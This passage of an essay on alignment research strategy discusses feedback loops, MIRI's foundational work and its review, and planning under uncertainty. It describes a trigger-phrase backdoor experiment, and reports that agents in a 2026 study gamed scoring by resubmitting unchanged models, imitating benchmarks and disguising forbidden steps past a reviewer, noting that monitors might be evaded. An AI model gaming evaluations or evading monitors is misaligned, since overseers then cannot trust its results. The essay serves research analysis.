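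He then asks whether each plan addresses that moment. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that the difficulty is keeping a system directed at any chosen aim once its abilities take off, and that truthfulness is harder to specify than, say, making as much diamond as possible. Keeping a system directed at making diamond would already be an enormous achievement, and the proposal assumes researchers can do the same with the harder aim. He makes much the same objection to plans to train a separate tool that reports what an AI system knows. The tool might work throughout training, then fail when the system starts to think in concepts the tool was not trained on.

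A team could measure truthfulness every week, watch it improve and learn nothing about whether the improvement would last. Soares complains that many researchers study some local feature of current models and call it alignment. They are encouraged when a language model learns to answer moral questions as readily as it learns to explain jokes. Soares never predicted that moral questions would be harder to train on, so this success doesn't count against his view. He fears "death by problem not assailed", in which catastrophe comes because researchers didn't work on the problem that causes it.

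That last argument makes his position difficult to test. If the decisive evidence arrives only when a system is already dangerous, Soares and his opponents will both take the same earlier experiments as support for their views. He may still be right, but other people have little besides his reasoning to go on. Christiano, by contrast, thinks earlier, weaker systems will probably reveal a good deal. Soares also expected the alternative he found most promising, conceptual work done partly by people MIRI supported, to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade.

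His argument for variety is easier to accept. He says he would begin to think the odds were good if a couple of hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches to the central problem, even if he doubted each one. A hundred independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each would produce at least one success about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for five such attempts. Quick feedback can reduce the number of attempts by drawing researchers toward the few that already show results.

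AI companies may strengthen this pull as their models improve. They hire safety researchers to work on their products, and the work is technically interesting and becomes more important as more people use the models. But if there is also an unsolved theoretical problem underneath, fewer people may be working on it as the critical period approaches. Some people call this prosaic capture, where "prosaic" means concerned with systems much like today's. AI research assistants could have a similar effect, since tasks they do badly start to look like an inefficient use of time next to tasks they speed up. These are conjectures about incentives, with no measurements behind them. Funders could take a fairly cheap precaution by reserving a meaningful minority of their money for research that fits neither the companies' needs nor the assistants' strengths.

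Raemon shares the concern. In replies to readers of the 2023 post, Raemon describes people drifting toward machine-learning experiments because these make it easier to show that they are doing something real, and neglecting the harder problems. In the introduction to a later series of posts, Raemon adds that quick, concrete exercises may miss the larger value they are meant to serve.

### From a feared future to an experiment

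Researchers can still run experiments on a question they reached by working backward from catastrophe. They can pick one claim in the threat model that could be false and work out what it implies about a system that exists or that they could build. They should also decide beforehand which result would count against the claim. Otherwise they can take a bad result as confirming their fear and a good one as showing only that the system they tested was too weak to be dangerous.

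Researchers can test part of the claim that a model could keep a harmful tendency through safety training by hiding it. They can train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, put it through ordinary safety training, and then use the phrase. If the model still misbehaves, developers cannot count on that training to remove a hidden tendency. The experiment does not show whether a model would ever develop such a tendency without somebody putting it there.

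Perez works both forward and backward when picking projects, and cites experiments of this kind as examples of his backward work. He recommends working forward because he thinks several existing research programmes are promising and short of people, so someone who works fast and well could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them. He says that people who think those programmes are unpromising or already overstaffed should choose differently, and that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on picking projects.

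Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is another example. Nobody can run that experiment with a superhuman system today, so in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one, which takes the place of the human supervisor. Because people can check the right answers themselves, they can measure how well the strong model avoids its supervisor's mistakes. The result applies to human supervisors only if their mistakes resemble the weak model's. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents that work as a step toward the larger question of what to do once models are smarter than people.

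Stuart Armstrong, whose exchange with Soares appears in the 2022 post, went further and concluded that more high-level philosophy and mathematics would not advance his problem, at least for the time being. The problem was how to make an AI system's goal adapt correctly when its picture of the world changes. His group built a small test from photographs of faces with words written across them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matched the expression, so a program could learn either one. In the unlabelled pictures, the word and the expression sometimes conflicted. A good program would detect that the labels had two possible meanings and ask a person which was intended.

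Armstrong said that these experiments had already improved his theoretical understanding. Soares thought that asking about ambiguous cases was sensible for any AI system, but that the test shed little light on how to direct a very powerful one. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. The disagreement is about whether the test resembles the future problem closely enough, and a higher score on it cannot settle that.

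### A large experiment on ten known failures

In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic published an unusually clear demonstration of what a good feedback loop can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. They chose ten failures that were already widely studied, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs), seeking power and inventing facts. Each failure had several benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring).

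For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing how it performed. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small public model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the other agents.

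The score measured how much of the distance to perfection the training had covered:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent, of the gap. The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

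The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, the leading methods also improved results on one further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke that behaviour.

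However, when the agents worked toward a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is the false-pass problem from the ten ideas, where a single test lets through methods that work only on that test. Using several different tests catches more of them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years of safety research experience to propose methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities, though failing to improve just one benchmark could give an idea a zero.

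The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. So the comparison is at least partly between working with feedback and working without it. Picking the best of 150 also overstates the agents' performance, as the researchers point out. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest score would still be about five points too high.

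According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. But in the same summary, Claude's best method was 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that one person closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent without testing anything.

The researchers then ran 30 trials in which agents had to begin with one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The particular starting point seems to have mattered little once an agent could test and revise, though this doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since both groups read the same survey of human research. Sharing results may have mattered more. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3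 to 17.1 per cent, though each arrangement was run only once.

Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and they weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating, so an agent that tried harder might avoid detection.

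### Failures without a benchmark

In the study, a method that reduced deception on several tests usually reduced it on a new test too. This is evidence that the agents changed how the models behave, at least within each kind of failure, and it gives some reason for hope about behaviour nobody measured during training.

This result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. The ten failures tested were all widely studied and had several usable benchmarks, so they cannot represent failures that are hard to test. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, but they could not check for worsening in failures that had no test. In about 60 hours,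 Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Both figures come from Petri, the same tool that guided the search, and cover only those ten failures.

The researchers later worded their claim more carefully. Their first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, relied on "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" to decide whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", and its title limits the claim to well-characterised failures. People still decide what a benchmark measures, and they can be wrong about that before any agent starts work.

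Some failures go unmeasured because they are rare. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. A company that handles a billion conversations should expect about a thousand cases. Other failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. In a week, one graphics processor can complete more than 300 half-hour trials but only two that last three days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than AI capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

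These limits affect Perez's question about whether ideas or people are scarcer. Wen and colleagues describe a field with far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, which is a reason to pick one and start. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. If automated labour becomes plentiful, the scarce contribution will be deciding which failures to measure and building tests that catch them. That is partly conceptual, and working backward from a specific threat is one way to do it.

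Chen and colleagues suggest training a program to predict which new failures a generation of models will have, using only what developers knew about the generation before it. Researchers could score its predictions against the failures of past generations, without waiting for a disaster. But the program could learn only from failures that people eventually noticed, so it would learn nothing from a model that had successfully hidden its aims.

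## The record of MIRI's foundational research

Critics of alignment research that never involves a real AI system are often criticizing MIRI, which is also the best-documented case. MIRI published its research plan in 2014, twelve researchers assessed some of the results for a funder in 2016, and MIRI has since given up most of the work. MIRI's history supports part of the criticism of research without feedback. It is weaker evidence against working backward from catastrophe, because MIRI chose many of its problems in another way.

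### What MIRI set out to do

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote and spoke about the danger of AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the plan for this research.

MIRI's foundational research starts from the older threat model, in which a powerful system deceives its operators and resists correction. MIRI says that to prevent this, developers must be able to make a system pursue its goals reliably, give it goals worth pursuing, and get it to cooperate when they correct their mistakes.

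Soares and Fallenstein don't think testing can show that developers have succeeded, because a powerful search can find solutions that nobody imagined. In a 2002 experiment, a program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Engineers who had simulated only the parts that seemed relevant would never have seen this solution.

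MIRI's researchers concluded that developers need to know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system solves it. Explaining why it works has to wait until the system exists, but theorists could start defining the problem in 2014. The researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, searching the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are approximating. MIRI wanted to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

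### Reasoning about what one has not yet worked out

One problem in the plan concerns mathematical and logical facts that a reasoner could work out but hasn't. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complex machine that takes in a ball through one opening and sends it out through one of two exits. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can express their doubt with ordinary probabilities. A person with the complete blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path is also unsure which exit it will take. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this second kind of doubt, which researchers call logical uncertainty.

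The problem arises because probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the reasoner is certain of the blueprint, and the blueprint implies that the ball leaves on the left, then "left" must have probability 1, even if working that out would take a century. The definition of π likewise determines its trillionth digit, so the theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for "the trillionth digit is 5", although a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would say one in ten.

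A theory that permits this kind of doubt still has to rule out bad answers. For one thing, probabilities should be consistent with the logical connections that a reasoner has noticed. The digit cannot be both 5 and 3, so those two probabilities should not add up to more than 1. Someone who gave each a probability of 0.7 would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 5, and another 70 cents for a ticket on 3. They would spend $1.40 and get back at most a dollar.

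The probabilities should also reflect patterns. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should think 5 and 3 about equally likely to come next. Giving 5 a probability of 0.9 and all the other digits 0.1 between them breaks no rule of logic, but it ignores the digits the reasoner has already seen.

MIRI's researchers wrote one paper on each requirement and found that the simple methods for meeting them conflicted. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, says that neither paper was particularly compelling alone and that the conflict was the interesting part. Attempts to resolve it led to logical induction, a method that treats probabilities as prices in a market for tickets like those above. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited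 amount. The researchers proved that a program can produce such prices, though much too slowly for practical use.

This research bears on catastrophe because an AI system that acts where people can't check it has to judge the consequences of its plans without time to calculate them all. Unless someone can say what good reasoning looks like under those conditions, nobody can tell whether the system is doing it. The argument is plausible, but it leaves a gap between an ideal standard of reasoning and the particular system a company builds. Soares and Fallenstein expected to close that gap only once such systems existed.

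### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares writes that in most cases MIRI's researchers "don't pick particular research directions by backchaining from imagined disaster scenarios". Instead, they imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for the parts of a safe AI system they still wouldn't know how to design. For example, they didn't know how such a system should reason about its own reasoning, so they worked on that. He compares this approach to tugging on a loose thread and says it is common in science.

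In 2017 MIRI said that its beliefs about how AI could go wrong informed all its research decisions, but that an open problem rarely corresponded to one particular failure. Its researchers worked on logical uncertainty because they expected it to help them understand advanced systems in general.

The 2014 plan supports this account. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that other researchers were neglecting, that mattered for safety in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to AI. They also wanted problems they could make progress on immediately, which is a rule for working forward. In effect, MIRI worked backward from catastrophe to the need for a theory, then forward from whatever theory it could make progress on. The two lines of reasoning were supposed to meet in a real AI system.

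One problem in the plan, the shutdown problem, did come almost directly from a feared disaster. It is the problem of giving an AI system preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to press the button itself or stop anyone else from pressing it.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and found its research hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

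Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, along with one or two outside experts. The outside experts were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of the logical uncertainty results, logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

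They found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on programs that reason about themselves. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy judged the output as a whole comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems in the plan was crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

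Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as the largest grant it had received to date. Open Philanthropy made this grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, saw value in having somebody pursue an unusual approach, and wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

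All four advisers worked on machine learning or favoured it as a route to safe AI, and Olah and Amodei later helped found Anthropic. A reader of Dewey's later comments on MIRI complained about this imbalance. But Christiano had worked on the kind of problem MIRI studied before moving toward machine learning, and he was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's research.

The choice of papers also affected the verdict. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff so it could judge what additional researchers might contribute, and it left out a game theory result that Soares thought outsiders were much more likely to admire.

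### What MIRI said in reply

Before the reviews, Soares gave a 20 per cent chance that outside reviewers would call one of the two logical uncertainty papers good, and an 8 per cent chance for the other. MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

If that is right, the reviews of quality are weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by good work of this kind 80 per cent of the time and by worthless work 95 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the work equally likely to be good or worthless should, after an unimpressed review, put the chance that it is worthless at only about 54 per cent. But this also means that MIRI has little useful outside feedback on quality, so a donor has to rely on MIRI's own judgement.

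The reviewers did catch mistakes, so MIRI could learn from outsiders whether its mathematics was correct, even when they could not judge whether it mattered. One reviewer wrote that problems in a proof made it impossible to confirm the main result of the paper that Soares thought had an 8 per cent chance of a good review. Soares had said beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

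On relevance, Soares argued that practical systems use shortcuts, and that a shortcut to a method that doesn't work probably won't work either. He did not claim that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems. Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares attached to his reply, measured progress by conceptual clarity. He and Fallenstein had found that Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making an AI system indifferent to its off switch failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress, because anyone who knows about it understands that the off switch is an unsolved problem. He expected the ideas that eventually mattered to be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs.

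Yudkowsky's standard lets theorists notice progress without a working system. It is also easy to meet, since a failed proposal can count as a success.

Soares thought his deeper disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers was that he was more pessimistic about aligning a powerful system whose reasoning nobody understands, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The second point matters more for judging the plan now. Soares agreed that developers would not, by default, have a principled understanding of how early superhuman systems reason, so the plan depended on persuading the field to build a different kind of system. Ten years later, the leading systems use deep learning, the case in which the advisers had expected the research to help least.

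### Dewey's estimate

Dewey said in 2017 that, after many conversations with MIRI, he found one simple argument most convincing. Developers who lack a satisfactory account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Soares largely agreed, but emphasized early design choices that look small and are hard to undo. He gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Programmers are still dealing with the resulting security flaws.

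Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He had looked for a case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system and hadn't found one. He also thought that a very promising theory would have attracted more support from AI researchers.

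His estimate fell to about 10 per cent once he took other research into account. He thought that training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of would probably serve much of the same purpose. If safety did require a deeper theory, he expected failures in earlier systems to reveal this in at least some cases. He was unsure of all these figures, and thought MIRI's more optimistic view had more than a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth.

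When the danger is extinction, a 10 per cent chance of significant help is a good reason to fund some research. Dewey favoured supporting enough of it to find out whether it was more important than it looked, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. Open Philanthropy's second grant was still larger than its first. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. By then, a machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy also said it had kept the first grant small partly because it had made few grants in the area, and a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

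### Results that other people could use

The game theory result that Open Philanthropy left out solved the grain of truth problem. Players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other if each starts by giving at least a small probability to the strategy the other is using. But a clever player's best strategy may be more complicated than anything the opponent has considered. The problem is to find a large set of strategies in which this never happens. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, says in its *Annual Review 2016* (2016) that Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein resolved this longstanding problem. Leike was an associate of the institute, and the other two worked at MIRI.

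Another result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Soares and Fallenstein cite work on programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round. Some of these programs cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will too, and no opponent can exploit them. Dewey, who doubted the value of MIRI's other theoretical work, thought its work on decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) was a very significant step forward in philosophy.

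MIRI's researchers could produce results of value to other fields, which weakens the explanation that they lacked ability, though none of this shows that their research made an AI system safer.

AI researchers were more interested in the parts of MIRI's plan closest to a feared disaster. By 2017, researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing papers on how AI systems could learn what people value and accept correction. Dewey contrasts this with the lack of interest in MIRI's work on ideal reasoning. So when MIRI started from a specific failure, such as a system that resists its off switch, other people could see why the problem mattered and work on it in their own way. They ignored the problems MIRI found by looking for gaps in the theory of ideal reasoning. If backchaining had caused MIRI's isolation, we would expect the opposite pattern.

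### Secrecy, and giving up on the research

In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions that it had begun the year before. Its researchers wanted to find different foundations for AI that would produce systems people could understand from the start. They did more programming than the earlier theorists had. MIRI also decided to keep its results private by default, because it feared that publishing them could help others build dangerous systems sooner. In 2020 it reported that the new directions had largely failed.

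A MIRI employee recalled in late 2025 that a large project in 2020 and 2021 was a bet on a speculative idea and produced essentially nothing. The employee still thinks it was the right bet at the time.

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. It moved toward public communication and policy in 2023 and announced the new strategy in January 2024. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wants an international agreement to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than people.

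A halt is a clearer goal than solving alignment, because anyone can see whether governments have signed an agreement and whether the largest companies are obeying it. The condition for ending the halt is less clear. MIRI wants it to last until people understand the technology drastically better and can keep reckless or malicious users from getting it. Somebody would still have to decide when that point had come, which is the old problem of recognising success.

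In 2022 Yudkowsky defended the years of research. He wrote that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". Nobody could be sure beforehand that the problem was too hard, so somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was all it took. The alternative, as he put it, was to choose easy and irrelevant problems and enjoy an illusion of progress. (The essay also gives advice about planning and morale in a world that he expects to end badly.)

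That is a good defence of making the attempt. Others can learn something about how hard the problem is from a serious attempt that fails, whereas success on an irrelevant problem may mislead them. But this defence doesn't show that MIRI chose the right method or stopped at the right time. Yudkowsky also leaves out Christiano's option of learning from failures in weaker systems.

MIRI's position was much the same going into 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The reviewer Clara Collier objected that Yudkowsky had developed the argument with hand-written programs in mind, then reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which are trained on human writing. A MIRI employee replied that the danger never depended on the type of system, and that neural networks increase it because people understand them less.

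The type of system mattered to the research, even if the employee is right about the danger. A theory of ideal reasoning is most useful to people who design the reasoning themselves, and companies that train neural networks mostly don't design it.

Potential donors also asked MIRI how it knew which of its projects had succeeded. The employee counted the early theoretical work and the book as clear successes. The employee also said that MIRI wanted to try unusual projects without justifying each one, rather than work only on projects whose benefits a donor could trace in a few obvious steps. Most of the unusual projects would fail, and a few would do very well.

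### Why the research fell short

A lack of feedback partly explains the failure. MIRI could check its proofs, but between its 2014 plan and its 2020 admission of failure, it had no agreed way to test whether its theory applied to the systems companies were building. Soares knew the work was hard to assess, and in 2016 he hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to. The later programme involved more coding and still failed, which suggests that feedback from code was not enough either. But outsiders can't conclude much from this, because they don't know what the researchers tried.

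The problem may also have been too hard for any method. MIRI believes something close to this, since it says the whole field has moved too slowly. If so, MIRI's failure is only weak evidence against conceptual research in particular. But MIRI judges other researchers' progress by its own view of what alignment requires, and researchers who expect alignment to be easier see more progress in the same experiments.

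MIRI was small. In 2016 Soares said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if he had enough money for nine core researchers and a handful of others. Yudkowsky complains that the problem never got the thousands of brilliant young people who go into theoretical physics. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, the year it reported failure. A much larger field might still have succeeded, but several years of growth at one organisation did not produce a solution.

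Six years is also a short time for basic science. If the most promising conceptual work needs about a century at its recent pace, as Soares later estimated, six years would cover about 6 per cent of it. The 2014 plan said that its problems would be worth solving whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred. That was a reasonable claim about the value of a finished theory, but there was little chance of finishing one in ten years. A planner who took the shorter estimate seriously would have needed partial results that developers could use.

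These explanations are compatible, and MIRI's history alone can't separate them, because we can't see how it would have done with more staff, or with the same staff and a different method. Its record does show that able people can work for years on a well-argued plan and produce correct, sometimes valuable mathematics without connecting it to the systems they are worried about. One case can't show how often that happens, or that starting from catastrophe was the cause.

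Secrecy can't explain the poor reviews of 2016, since MIRI had published most of the reviewed work. Secrecy may have hurt the later programme by keeping away people who could have pointed out mistakes. It also removed much of the benefit that Yudkowsky claims for a serious attempt. A researcher now looking for new foundations for AI knows that MIRI tried and gave up, but can't read what it tried or where it got stuck, and may spend years repeating the same mistakes.

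## Plans that only work if the future turns out a certain way

MIRI's 2014 plan depended on a kind of AI that developers didn't go on to build, but Soares and his colleagues at least hoped to persuade them to build it. Other planners just assume that the future will turn out the way their plans require.

Suppose a researcher works backward from a future in which no company releases a dangerous AI system. Before that, companies would have to recognise deception in their models, and before that, somebody would have to build tools that reliably read a model's internal workings. The researcher thinks the tools are fifteen years away and dangerous systems are five years away, so no route reaches the goal in the future they think most likely. On paper, they can fix the plan by adding a treaty that delays dangerous systems by ten years. The steps then connect, and the researcher can start work on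 the tools immediately.

If the researcher also campaigns for the treaty, or has evidence that other people are close to getting one, the plan accounts for how the treaty could come about. Otherwise, the plan would be good only if there were a treaty, and it gives no reason to expect one.

### The argument for betting on a better world

The researcher may accept that the treaty is unlikely and defend the plan anyway. Without a treaty, they say, AI will kill everyone whatever they do. They conclude that they should do whatever works best in futures with a treaty, because their choices matter only there.

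This reasoning is valid when its premise is true. Suppose a card player will lose on the opponent's next turn unless they draw one of two particular cards from the forty left in their deck. The player has a 5 per cent chance of drawing one, and should play to make the most of those two cards because any other strategy is certain to lose.

Plans about AI rarely meet that condition. Suppose the treaty has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the tools would raise the chance of survival by five percentage points if it does. The plan then adds half a point overall. A different project that raises the chance of survival from 3 to 4 per cent in the 90 per cent of futures without a treaty adds 0.9 points. A researcher who ignores those futures because "we're lost anyway" is nearly right about them, but chooses the worse project.

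A planner can make a related mistake by imagining that things went well and preparing for that world. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and humanity survives 90 per cent of the time if it is easy and 10 per cent of the time if it is hard. Alignment is then easy in nine out of ten futures where humanity survives, so this planner will concentrate on the world where help is least needed. If one project adds two percentage points to the chance of survival in the easy world and another adds four in the hard world, the planner will choose the first, even though it adds only one point overall and the second adds two.

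### Yudkowsky's objections

In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader knows of strong arguments that the scheme won't work but wants to act as though it will, reasoning that everyone will die otherwise. Yudkowsky tells the reader not to, calling this an undignified way to die. He offers "dignity" as a quick test for people who don't want to work through the arguments.

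His most basic objection is that he expects surviving worlds to contain people who kept working on the situation as they saw it, rather than betting on one lucky development, until something went unexpectedly well. Those people would also have had the resources and clear heads to use it. Some pleasant surprise is much more likely than the particular one a planner has bet on. If there are twenty possible lucky developments, each independent and 1 per cent likely, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

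But someone who prepares for one development can prepare for it better. If specific preparation adds 20 points when its development happens, and the chance of that is 1%, it is worth 0.2 points overall. To beat that, general readiness has to add more than about 1.1 points on average in the futures with at least one surprise. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that it does, and nobody has a sample of surviving worlds to check. Another weakness of his advice, which Kingsley's advice to build general advantage shares, is that people have to guess which resources an unknown opportunity would require.

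He also warns that people keep adding convenient assumptions after the first. When they run into another unwelcome fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it isn't. They rarely keep count of these assumptions, so they don't notice how improbable their imagined world has become.

He also objects that schemes in unfamiliar fields look more feasible than they are. He would give perhaps a 50 per cent chance to a scheme that seemed, even to him, certain to work in theory, and no chance to one that seemed 40 per cent likely to work. He compares AI to rocketry, where a designer who has misunderstood something basic usually ends up with a rocket that explodes earlier than anyone feared, rather than one that reaches its target on half the fuel.

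The drop from 40 per cent to zero should not be taken literally, and Yudkowsky offers no data for it. But correcting for optimism can change which plan looks best, because it lowers the value of plans with more untested steps by a larger proportion. If a planner has overestimated the chance that each untested step will succeed by a factor of two, a plan with one such step is worth half of what they thought, and a plan with five is worth about 3 per cent of it.

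Finally, he thinks these schemes usually do harm. They take money and people away from work on the world as it is, and their inventors can dismiss any criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Elsewhere in the essay, he considers a group that raises money by lying about how much hope there is. If a real opportunity appeared later, the group would need the people it had deceived to trust it. The loss of trust is easy to overlook because it would do harm mostly in futures the group had stopped thinking about.

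### Adding up all the worlds

A fair comparison includes every future, weighted by its probability:

value of a plan = sum over possible worlds of (probability of that world) × (chance of success there with the plan − chance of success there without it)

That term is negative in worlds where the plan makes success less likely and zero in worlds where it changes nothing, however good or bad those worlds are.

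Suppose a plan works only if five independent assumptions hold, each with a probability of 0.3. The probability that all five hold is 0.3^5, or 0.00243. If the plan would then raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, it raises the overall chance by 0.00243 × 20 = 0.0486 percentage points. A project that raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, but does so in half of all possible futures, raises the overall chance by slightly more, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 percentage points.

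A small side effect could also make the ambitious plan harmful overall. If the plan lowers the chance of survival by just 0.05 percentage points in the worlds where its assumptions fail, the overall chance falls by 0.99757 × 0.0005, or about 0.000499, which outweighs the plan's expected benefit.

Multiplying 0.3 by itself is only correct if the assumptions are independent. If every sweet in a jar is the same colour, and that colour is equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance that the first hundred sweets are blue is one in three, because the first one settles the colour of the rest. Similarly, if the planner's five assumptions hold in exactly the same worlds, perhaps because they all follow from governments taking AI risk seriously, their joint probability is 0.3. The plan is then worth 0.06, 120 times as much as the modest project. In a less extreme case, the first assumption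 has a probability of 0.3 and each later one has a probability of 0.8 if the earlier ones hold. The joint probability is then about 0.12 and the plan is worth about 0.025.

One assumption in a plan can also make another less likely. A planner may count on slow AI progress to leave time for research, and on highly capable AI assistants to do the research soon. Each might be 30 per cent likely, which would make the chance of both 9 per cent if they were independent. But slow progress makes such assistants less likely, so the chance of both could be well under 9 per cent.

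Critics of ambitious plans can abuse this arithmetic by listing steps that a plan doesn't need. If any one of the five developments would be enough, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. Before multiplying, a planner should ask whether each step is required, and how likely it would be if the earlier ones had already happened.

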